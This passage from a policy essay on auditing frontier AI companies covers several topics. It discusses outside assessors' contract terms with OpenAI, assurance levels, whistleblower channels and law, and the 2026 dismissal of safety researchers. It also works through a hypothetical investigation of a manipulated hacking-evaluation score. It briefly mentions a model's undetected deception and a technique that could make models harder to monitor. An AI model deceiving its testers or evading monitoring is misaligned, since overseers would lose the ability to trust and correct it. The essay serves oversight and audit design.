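The most useful concession in Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI may be the right to describe the restrictions on what it can report. Mowshowitz quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something that OpenAI declines to confirm formally, Apollo can't publish it without independent proof, but it can report that OpenAI declined.

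Publicly recording a company's refusal to disclose information gives the company some reason not to hide things. But readers will know only that something is missing, and a company with a serious problem may prefer a few bad headlines about secrecy to revealing the problem.

A company can also delay the report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that staff chose only the favourable runs, because publishing that finding endangers nobody. The contract should let the auditor publish after a fixed period, such as 30 days. Any extension should apply only to the details of an unrepaired security hole.

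Even a complete and timely report can change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The rule proposed earlier for internal auditors, that an overdue serious finding blocks the next release, could apply to outsiders' findings too.

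### What each level of audit can rule out

A company can call either a two-week test or a year-long investigation an "independent audit". To distinguish them, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which reflect how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | How the auditor works | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically spends a few weeks on one system and relies heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find; any deliberate concealment |
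| AAL-2 | Spends months gathering direct evidence, and checks that the tested model is the one in use | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Stays for years, with access to any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
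| AAL-4 | Monitors continuously and assumes that the company may be trying to deceive | Deliberate deception, such as hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; tampered hardware from suppliers |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million a year, though they stress that the figures are very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with enough early investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year.

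In the hypothetical biology test, an AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the 47 per cent score that staff produced by changing ten grades. An AAL-2 auditor who reran the test and graded the answers afresh would have a good chance of finding that the model was over the threshold. But if managers had spent months hiding a series of runs, even AAL-2 might not be enough, because auditors at that level assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

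The right level therefore depends on whom the auditor suspects. If one tester has deceived the company, its managers can open the logs and help the auditor find out what happened, so an AAL-2 audit may be adequate. If the managers are involved, they control the evidence. Only the two highest levels are designed for that case, and neither was ready for use when Brundage and colleagues wrote. For now, outside audits can make it harder for leaders to rig a result but can't rule it out.

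The August investigation had much better records than a typical AAL-1 audit, but its six days, narrow scope and reliance on OpenAI for data put it closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2. Apollo Research's four months would be long enough for AAL-2, at least on the questions its agreement covers, but Apollo would also have to base its conclusions on direct evidence rather than on what OpenAI tells it.

People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal, and all three organizations could gain work if companies adopted it. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing it recommends. There is less reason to doubt its descriptions of what each level misses, because they don't make the auditors' current work look good.

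Brundage and colleagues also say that if a company refuses access to records without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields already do. For example, if OpenAI would not release the logs of an abandoned run, the auditor would report that she could not confirm the model's score, rather than give a clean opinion with a footnote about missing data. OpenAI would then lose the benefit of having passed. Companies need a quick way to appeal, since some of the auditor's requests will be unreasonable.

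### A checklist for judging independence

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are detailed enough to test against a checklist.

| Question | Terms of the Transluce pilot | How well they protect independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor and its staff? | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it embeds | Poorly |
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Fairly well |
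| Does the auditor hope for more work? | Both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details | Poorly |
| Who decides what the auditor can see? | OpenAI agrees to a list of records and decides on any further requests | Poorly |
| Can the auditor disclose refusals? | Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions | Well |
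| Who controls the report? | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | Fairly well |
| Can the auditor publish all its results? | Not those about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Poorly |
| Who reads the full version? | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Well |
| Where can the auditor appeal? | To OpenAI's executives and the committee, or directly to the committee | Well |

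One bad term can cancel several good ones, so counting the good and bad answers isn't enough. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious bad term. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception by a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. OpenAI understandably wants to keep unreleased products secret, but it could do that and still let Transluce publish a general description of the problem after six months, without naming the model or explaining how it works.

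OpenAI's power to approve staff is easier to defend, because OpenAI has good reason to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But it could also use the power to keep out the researcher most likely to find a problem. OpenAI should have to give the committee a written reason for each rejection, and Transluce should publish the number of people rejected.

Even without a fee, the prospect of a second assessment gives Transluce a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI. OpenAI could remove much of that pressure by signing the 2027 agreement before it sees the pilot's results. It could also leave the renewal decision to the board committee, which will have read the full report.

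The published terms don't say whether OpenAI can observe or influence the tests Transluce runs on OpenAI's equipment. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments that prevent the company from doing either. Transluce can use some of its own tests, so it should ask for a written guarantee that the people who train the models can't read them. Security staff could still watch for attempts to copy data out of the building.

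Transluce plans to record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors do the same, readers will be able to compare how much each company allowed. Transluce's six weeks start in early December 2026 and should end around mid-January. The list of requests OpenAI declined is worth reading before the findings, because it will show how far Transluce could go beyond the records OpenAI had agreed to in advance.

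## Running a channel for staff who see interference

An outside auditor can request only records she has reason to think exist. The people who ran the test may know which run is missing from the report, or who asked for another look at the borderline grades. A *whistleblower channel* gives them a protected way to report this, inside the company or to an authority.

### What happened when staff spoke up

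In the bank frauds that Cummings and colleagues studied, customers and staff who complained or grew suspicious exposed far more cases than software did. A tip to an outside body exposed the cheating at Daihatsu, which the company's internal audits had missed. At KPMG, one partner's concerns about a leaked inspection list reached the firm's management, which told the regulator.

Other warnings achieved nothing. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the test-beating software in 2006, but they took their objections to the manager who then approved it. More than three years before the SEC sued HealthSouth, Diana Henze reported suspected fraud there to an official who couldn't get the records. The outcome of a report depended heavily on who received it and what that person could do.

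In 2022, Microsoft used the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan to Sam Altman. Microsoft at first denied this, but reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee reported it.

In the other case, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would put the release dates at risk. This account came from The New York Times, and twenty House Democrats repeated it in a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). If the account is accurate, the warning went to people responsible for the schedule it threatened.

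These cases are known because somebody spoke up and somebody else eventually listened. They can't show how often staff keep quiet, or how many reports companies act on without publicity.

Some arithmetic shows why small changes in willingness to report could matter. Suppose six people at the hypothetical company can see that someone changed ten grades, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

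1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

or 47 per cent. If a better channel raised each person's chance to 25 per cent, the total would be 82 per cent. If they had seen a colleague punished and their chances fell to 5 per cent, it would be about 26 per cent. The true figures are probably lower, because people don't decide independently. Each of the six may assume that another will speak, and all of them may hold shares.

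### One report, from first message to answer

Eight working days before the launch, a grader on a temporary contract opens the biology results. Ten answers she passed are now marked as fails, and she didn't change the marks.

The channel should accept reports from anyone who works or has worked on the audit, including contractors, former staff and outside assessors. They shouldn't need proof of fraud, only a reasonable belief that something is wrong. If a report concerns specific answers in the audit, they can give the answers' numbers instead of copying the text, since the content may be dangerous.

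A staff member who sees interference reports it through a website run by an outside firm. She doesn't log in with her company account, because the company's records could then identify her. The site gives her a code for a private mailbox, where the auditor can ask her questions without learning her name. A one-way form would be much less useful, because many first reports leave out the detail an auditor needs to find the right file.

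Anonymity is weak in a team this small. Only six people could have seen the change, so a manager who learns of the report has a one in six chance of guessing who wrote it, and a better chance if one of the six has complained before. The auditor can reduce this risk by including the ten answers in her next scheduled check of grades, so that the team sees an ordinary audit request and has no reason to look for an informant.

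The report goes to the head of audit and to a director on the board committee at the same time, so neither can suppress it alone. The head of research doesn't get a copy. The head of audit must already have the read-only account described earlier, or she'll be in the same position as HealthSouth's compliance official.

Someone may need to report the head of audit or the chief executive, so the form should ask who is involved, and the software should leave those people off the list of recipients. A report about the chief executive would go to an independent director and a law firm the committee has hired. Staff shouldn't have to ask for this route, because the request might reach the wrong person. The chief executive also shouldn't have an administrator's account on the system.

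With eight days left, the deadlines have to be short.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system sends the grader a receipt and sends the report to both recipients |
| 1 | The head of audit secures the logs and puts any questions in the mailbox |
| 3 | She compares the grades with the original entries and decides whether the report could affect the launch |
| 4 | The committee either holds the launch and opens an investigation, or gives the grader its reasons for not doing so |
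| Every 5 days after that | The grader gets an update until the case closes |

The auditor has to give the grader a specific reply, not just "We have looked into your concern." If the auditor writes that a second reviewer regraded all ten answers and recorded a reason for each, the grader can respond that she knows of an eleventh, or that the reasons appeared two days after the grades changed. Someone who gets no reply may also conclude that the company did nothing and report the matter outside the company. The auditor may have to withhold disciplinary details about other staff, but she can still report what she checked.

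Retaliation is hard to prevent when it looks like ordinary management. Instead of dismissing this grader, the company can let her contract expire. As one remedy, she could give her name only to the outside firm. For two years, the company would send the firm a list of the audit staff it planned to dismiss or demote, or whose contracts it did not plan to renew. If her name appeared, the firm would alert the committee, and her manager would have to show reasons for the decision that did not depend on her report. If she agreed, the firm could then tell the committee who she was.

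The first page of the site should list the authorities that accept reports and state that nobody needs the company's permission to contact them. Companies often prefer staff to report internally first, which is usually faster, but requiring it would give dishonest managers time to tamper with the evidence.

### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires part of this. A large developer must have an internal process for anonymous reports, update the person who reported every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These intervals are too long for a release review. The contract grader's first update could arrive after the launch, and a quarter is nearly as long as the average gap between major models.

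The law's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluation engineer should qualify, but a contract grader might not, and a storage engineer who notices someone deleting logs might not either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes part of the problem to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. More general California law also protects employees who report to the government or within the company.

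SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger only if that danger is catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and argues that it is too high. Staff who report gamed audits have another route to protection, because SB 53 also covers reports that the company has broken the act. The act requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it.

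If the hypothetical company announced that its model had passed, and managers knew about the ten changed grades, an evaluator could report the announcement as a false statement without having to predict 50 deaths. The evaluator's case is less clear if one tester deceived everyone else, because the ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The evaluator could still argue that the company had failed to follow its framework.

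If an employee goes to court and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps the employee because the developer usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, covers a wider group, including contractors and former staff. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The person reporting may also go straight to an authority. The directive protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public or an earlier report that nobody acted on. An evaluator who works in San Francisco for a company that sells in Europe may not be able to rely on these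 protections.

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

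Grassley's bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. That would suit AI testing, because much of what an evaluator might fear is legal. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, through the AI Act | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
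|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for the most serious risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and some others | Employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over the matter | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases | People inside and outside the company |
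| Main gap for a gamed audit | Contractors and staff in other jobs | Staff outside Europe | Congress had not passed it by August 2026 |

Congress could also weaken existing whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would set aside state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Staff could lose protection unless the final text spared SB 53's whistleblower rules or replaced them with rules at least as strong.

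### OpenAI's 2024 exit terms and today's policies

A company can also use contracts to discourage people from speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Departing staff had sixty days to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the events where they could sell their equity, so even those who kept it had reason to stay quiet. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

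In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. In July, Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, and that employees had warned of rushed safety tests on the company's latest model.

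The published policies now cover reporting in more detail. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff report suspected breaches through the company's separate policy on raising concerns, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a new process for raising safety issues. Anthropic's rule has the advantage of letting staff take a complaint about the responsible officer, who would normally handle it, to a director instead.

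A company can promise not to retaliate, but it is hard to check whether the company keeps that promise. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI denied any connection and said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They observe that almost nobody outside the company can prove which account is true. A board committee with the personnel file and the dates of her objections would be in a much better position to do so.

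### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each gave a separate account on social media.

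| | Reason the person says OpenAI gave | The person's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

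Korbak says he got his explanation orally, with no details of what he had said or when, and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. Balesni's work included persuading several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with directors and senior executives and understood they supported it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

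Korbak and colleagues also deny a separate accusation, that they were the source for a September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make models harder to monitor. They write that they don't know who the source was, and that the article damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits for such techniques. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

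OpenAI disputes their version. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports the company's statement that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link it to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

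The House Democrats' letter says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR to investigate the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three had been fighting to keep AI systems' workings visible and to let outsiders look at them.

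Disappearing messages fit either account. Someone leaking secrets would want them, but someone else might use them out of habit or to protect sensitive conversations. Once the messages are gone, it is also harder for either side to prove what was in them.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it or which rules each researcher broke, and it has not published the findings of its investigation. It may have good reasons, since a full explanation could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect and expose former employees to further accusations. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

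#### The claimed chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what OpenAI allows. They argue that everyone has to guess what is acceptable if conduct that was normal one month can end a career the next. Wang warned more bluntly that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI answered with an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside safety groups.

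So far, the evidence for a chilling effect comes mainly from three people who are in a dispute with OpenAI. But they are in contact with former colleagues, and such an effect wouldn't require the company to have done anything wrong, because staff respond to what they believe happened. If OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals but kept those grounds secret, an evaluator might still decide not to answer an assessor's question.

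OpenAI could test this without disclosing the case. It could compare how many reports its internal channel received, and how many staff agreed to speak to assessors, before and after October. The board committee could also survey staff anonymously, asking whether they would report a changed grade and whom they would tell.

### A written rule for talking to auditors

A company may invite an outside auditor to learn things that its confidentiality policy forbids staff to tell outsiders. An employee who is told to cooperate with the audit then has to decide, for each thing they say, which instruction applies.

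The law gives staff limited protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote on social media that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to the press or private third parties. Based on what is known so far, Nolan concludes that the three researchers probably wouldn't qualify for legal protection. Bullock had no firm view of the dismissals, but thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

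OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, which largely relays Aschenbrenner's own account, the main official reason was that he had leaked information in a memo he shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said he had removed the confidential parts, but OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. An employee and a company can evidently disagree in good faith about whether a sentence is confidential, so it is risky to leave the question until after the employee has sent it.

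A written rule for each audit could settle most such questions beforehand. Before the auditor arrives, the company and the auditor would agree on the following:

- **People.** The rule names the staff who may talk to the auditor about the company's work, and the auditor's team.
- **Information.** One list covers what staff may share freely, such as test transcripts and grading notes. Another covers what they may never share, such as passwords and model weights.
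- **Questions in between.** A named official answers within one working day, in writing. If the official is late, the question goes to the board committee's lawyer.
- **Tools.** Everyone uses an approved messaging system that keeps a complete record. Disappearing messages stay off, and neither the audited team nor the auditor can delete anything.
- **Safe harbour.** The company can't punish anyone for sharing what the rule or the official allowed, even if it later decides that the permission was a mistake.
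- **Interference.** Anyone may tell the auditor that someone is manipulating, obstructing or delaying the audit, without asking permission or informing the company.

The last of these would require OpenAI to change its agreement with Apollo Research. Under that agreement, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI could keep that rule for general technical discussion. Apollo already has a duty to protect OpenAI's secrets, so an employee who tells Apollo about a missing run hasn't made the run public.

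Under this rule, Korbak's case would have depended on whether the permitted list covered a particular message to METR, and both sides would have had a copy of the message. Some of Balesni's contacts with other organisations weren't part of an audit, so covering them would have required a similar rule for joint projects between companies. If the directors and executives who reportedly supported the work had signed such a rule, there would be less doubt about what he was allowed to do.

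Wang's account concerns access to a mailbox, so no rule about auditors would have helped. A better control would make delegated access expire on a set date, such as thirty days after the recruiting work began. The IT department's records could also confirm when she asked it to remove her access. OpenAI says the violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluator, and a rule about that contact would not resolve any allegations beyond it.

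The rule also needs a procedure for suspected breaches. The company may have to suspend an employee's access immediately, because someone who is stealing a model could take more of it within hours. Before dismissing the employee, it should tell them in writing which clause it believes they broke and what information was involved, and give them time to reply. If the employee worked with auditors or had recently used the whistleblower channel, someone outside their chain of command should decide whether to dismiss them. These steps would make a justified dismissal easier to defend.

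A company may need to search employees' personal phones for evidence if they discuss its secrets on them, but the search could also reveal that an employee has contacted a regulator or a lawyer. An approved messaging system would give the company much less reason to search personal phones. If it still had to search one, an outside lawyer could do so and pass on only the messages relevant to the suspected leak.

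### Leaks, false reports and loss of trust

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal notes that the October dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The design of an unreleased model could be worth a lot to a competitor or a foreign government, and a thief might claim to be a whistleblower after getting caught.

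A good channel should reduce this risk, because it lets staff report evidence without copying it. The contract grader only needs to send ten answer numbers, and the head of audit can open the files herself. Protection should also cover only what the report requires. An employee who tells the attorney general that a run is missing doesn't need to attach the model's weights, and the company should be free to punish anyone who posts them online.

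Most reports may be mistaken. Suppose the channel receives 40 reports in a year, four of which describe real interference, and each takes six hours to check against the logs. Checking them all would take one auditor 240 hours, or six working weeks, about as long as reading 1,000 transcripts from a single test. That is a modest amount of time for finding four cases of gaming. Auditors would also learn something useful from many of the 36 mistaken reports, such as that nobody understands a particular grading tool.

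Some reports could be deliberately false. A rival team might try to delay a launch, or an employee who expects to be dismissed might file a complaint to gain protection. A report alone should therefore not block a launch. The auditor can secure the records immediately, which takes almost no effort, and the committee should hold the launch only if the first check supports the report or if someone is preventing the check. The company should protect people who were honestly wrong, but may discipline those who knew that a report was false. It should have to prove that they knew, because otherwise managers could treat every unproven report as a lie.

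Loss of trust is harder to deal with. OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and any company whose staff share dangerous secrets could say the same. Testers who think a colleague may report them might stop discussing doubtful grades openly, and the audit would lose some of its best information. It would help to ask for reports about records and events rather than a colleague's attitude or loyalty, to close innocent cases quickly, and to tell the people concerned that the matter is over.

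The company can publish yearly figures for how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them and what share it upheld. Staff can then see that people use the channel, although a small company may have to combine several years so that nobody can identify a case. A year with no reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were too afraid to report. To check whether the channel works, a director could have a grade changed each quarter, report it through the public form, and time how long the company takes to find the change and reply.

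## Investigating a suspected case

The hypothetical company has also tested its model on 200 hacking tasks. Under its framework, a model that solves 30 per cent or more needs stronger safeguards before launch. The first draft of the test report gave a score of 34 per cent (68 tasks). The second draft, nine days later, gave 26 per cent (52 tasks) and didn't explain the change. A reviewer who kept both drafts tells the head of audit about the difference.

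Someone may have cheated, but luck, a faulty script or a proper correction could also have lowered the score. With a launch approaching, the company needs to know within days how dangerous the model is. Finding out whether anyone did anything wrong will take longer, and the safety decision shouldn't wait for that.

### The US rules on research misconduct

Universities face similar suspicions about laboratory results. The US Department of Health and Human Services has rules for handling them at institutions that take Public Health Service money for biomedical or behavioural research. The revised rules (Federal Register, 2024) cover allegations received since 1 January 2026. An AI company without such funding doesn't have to follow them, but it could copy most of the procedure.

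The rules define *fabrication* as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". *Falsification* means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the record does not accurately represent the research. Inventing a transcript would be fabrication, and leaving out the highest-scoring run would usually be falsification.

To find misconduct, an institution must show a significant departure from the accepted practices of the field. It must also show that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness includes indifference to a known risk of falsification. The standard of proof is a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct.

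These definitions miss some gaming, such as when staff run a weak test and describe it accurately in the report. They are also hard to apply because AI evaluation has few accepted practices to depart from. A dated test plan helps with both problems, because the company can treat an unexplained departure from its own plan as the breach.

The federal deadlines are far too long for a company that releases a major model about every 110 days. The right-hand column lists suggested shorter deadlines.

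| Step | Federal rule | Hypothetical company |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment: is the allegation specific and credible? | Promptly, from information that is easy to get | One working day |
| Inquiry: does the evidence justify a full investigation? | 90 days | Five working days |
| Investigation | Begins within 30 days and ends within 180 | 30 working days |
| Accused person's comments on the draft report | 30 days, within the 180 | Five working days, within the 30 |
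| Decision | In writing, by an official who does not run the process | In writing, by the board committee |

### Securing the records and choosing investigators

Current federal regulations (eCFR) require an institution, whenever possible, to secure the records before or when it tells the accused person. Volkswagen's lawyer did the opposite by warning engineers about a preservation order before it took effect.

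The head of audit therefore copies everything on the first day: both drafts with their version histories, the transcripts and grades, the scripts, the settings file, the change log and the team's messages. The rule allows copies from shared equipment if their value as evidence is about the same as the originals', so colleagues can keep using the server. The Office of Research Integrity (2025), which oversees these cases, has published non-binding guidance on identifying the relevant records.

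She also makes an inventory. A template from COGR, an association of research institutions, has spaces to record whether each item is an original or a copy, where and from whom the institution took it, and whether it did so before or after notifying the accused. The timing matters if someone later claims that a file changed between the notification and the collection.

Under the rule, knowingly destroying records after learning of the allegation is evidence of misconduct, and so is claiming to have the records but refusing to hand them over. A log that an automatic clean-up deleted last month doesn't meet either test.

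Investigators must have no unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts of interest. That is difficult at an AI company, where most employees own shares. The board committee could appoint an outside lawyer, an evaluation specialist from another organisation and one internal auditor who knows the systems. None of them should report to anyone whose launch is waiting on the outcome. If the allegation concerns the head of audit, someone else has to run the investigation.

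Universities also have an outside check that AI companies lack. Within 30 days of deciding to investigate, they must send the inquiry report to the Office of Research Integrity, which can order them to complete a case they want to close early. An AI company could send its external auditor an equivalent report, although the auditor couldn't order the company to finish the investigation.

### Testing whether luck explains the drop

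If the two scores came from separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 200 + 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.046

The drop of 0.08 is about 1.75 times its standard error, a ratio called *z*. Luck alone would produce a change at least this big, in either direction, about 8 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

But both drafts cover the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing such scores question by question, because a question that is hard in one test is usually hard in the other. Comparing the results in pairs removes the variation that the two tests share. The reviewer finds that 20 tasks changed: 18 went from solved to unsolved and two went the other way. The standard error is now

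√((20 ÷ 200 − 0.08²) ÷ 200) ≈ 0.022

and *z* is about 3.7. If only luck were involved, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would then occur about once in 2,500 cases.

The same eight-point drop could be much weaker evidence if more tasks had changed.

| Tasks that changed | Solved to unsolved | Unsolved to solved | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
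| 20 | 18 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 33 | 17 | 2.3 |
| 84 | 50 | 34 | 1.8 |

Even a *z* of 3.7 may be too high. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that applied here, *z* would fall to between 1.5 and 2.2. The investigators can check by running the same model twice with the same settings and counting how many task results change. According to *evalci* (2026), the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

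The investigators also need to know whether the second draft used new answers. If the team had only regraded the old transcripts, random variation in the model's answers could not explain any changed result, and every change would come from a grader, a script or an edit. In this case the server's logs show a second run.

A second team then reruns the test on the original version of the model, which it identifies by its fingerprint. It runs every task ten times and averages the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions, and finds that the first is typically larger when two models answer the same questions. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces the noise a great deal. The choice of questions adds no noise here, because the dispute is about these 200 tasks. With 2,000 attempts, the standard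 error is at most about one percentage point, small enough to tell 34 per cent from 26.

### Error, correction or manipulation

The change log shows that an engineer made two changes between the runs. She removed a file that gave away the solutions to four tasks, and she cut the time limit for every task from 60 minutes to 20. The model had solved those four tasks only with the file, and it had needed more than 20 minutes for each of the other 14 tasks that it failed in the second run. The two tasks that it solved only in the second run look like luck.

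With the file removed and the 60-minute limit restored, the rerun averages 32 per cent. The engineer's correction was therefore legitimate, but it accounts for only two of the eight points, and the model is probably still over the threshold.

| Evidence | Points to error | Points to a legitimate correction | Points to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No link to when the team saw the score | Follows the discovery of a specific fault | Follows an unwelcome score, with reasons added later |
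| Tasks affected | Any, including tests where the company wants a high score | Every task with the same fault, solved or not | Only tasks the model solved |
| Record | Nobody noticed the fault | An entry with a reason and a second person's approval | A missing or misleading entry |
| Rerun | The score recovers once someone repairs the fault | The score stays down with the correction in place | The score recovers under the original plan |

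None of these signs is enough on its own to show gaming. A team may find a real fault only because a surprising score prompted it to check, so even a legitimate correction can follow bad news. Investigators should ask whether the team looked equally hard for faults that had lowered the score.

The shorter time limit looks bad for the engineer. She introduced it three hours after the first score circulated, the test plan specified 60 minutes, and the second draft doesn't mention the change. The tests for the launch announcement kept the longer limit.

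### Hearing the accused and deciding

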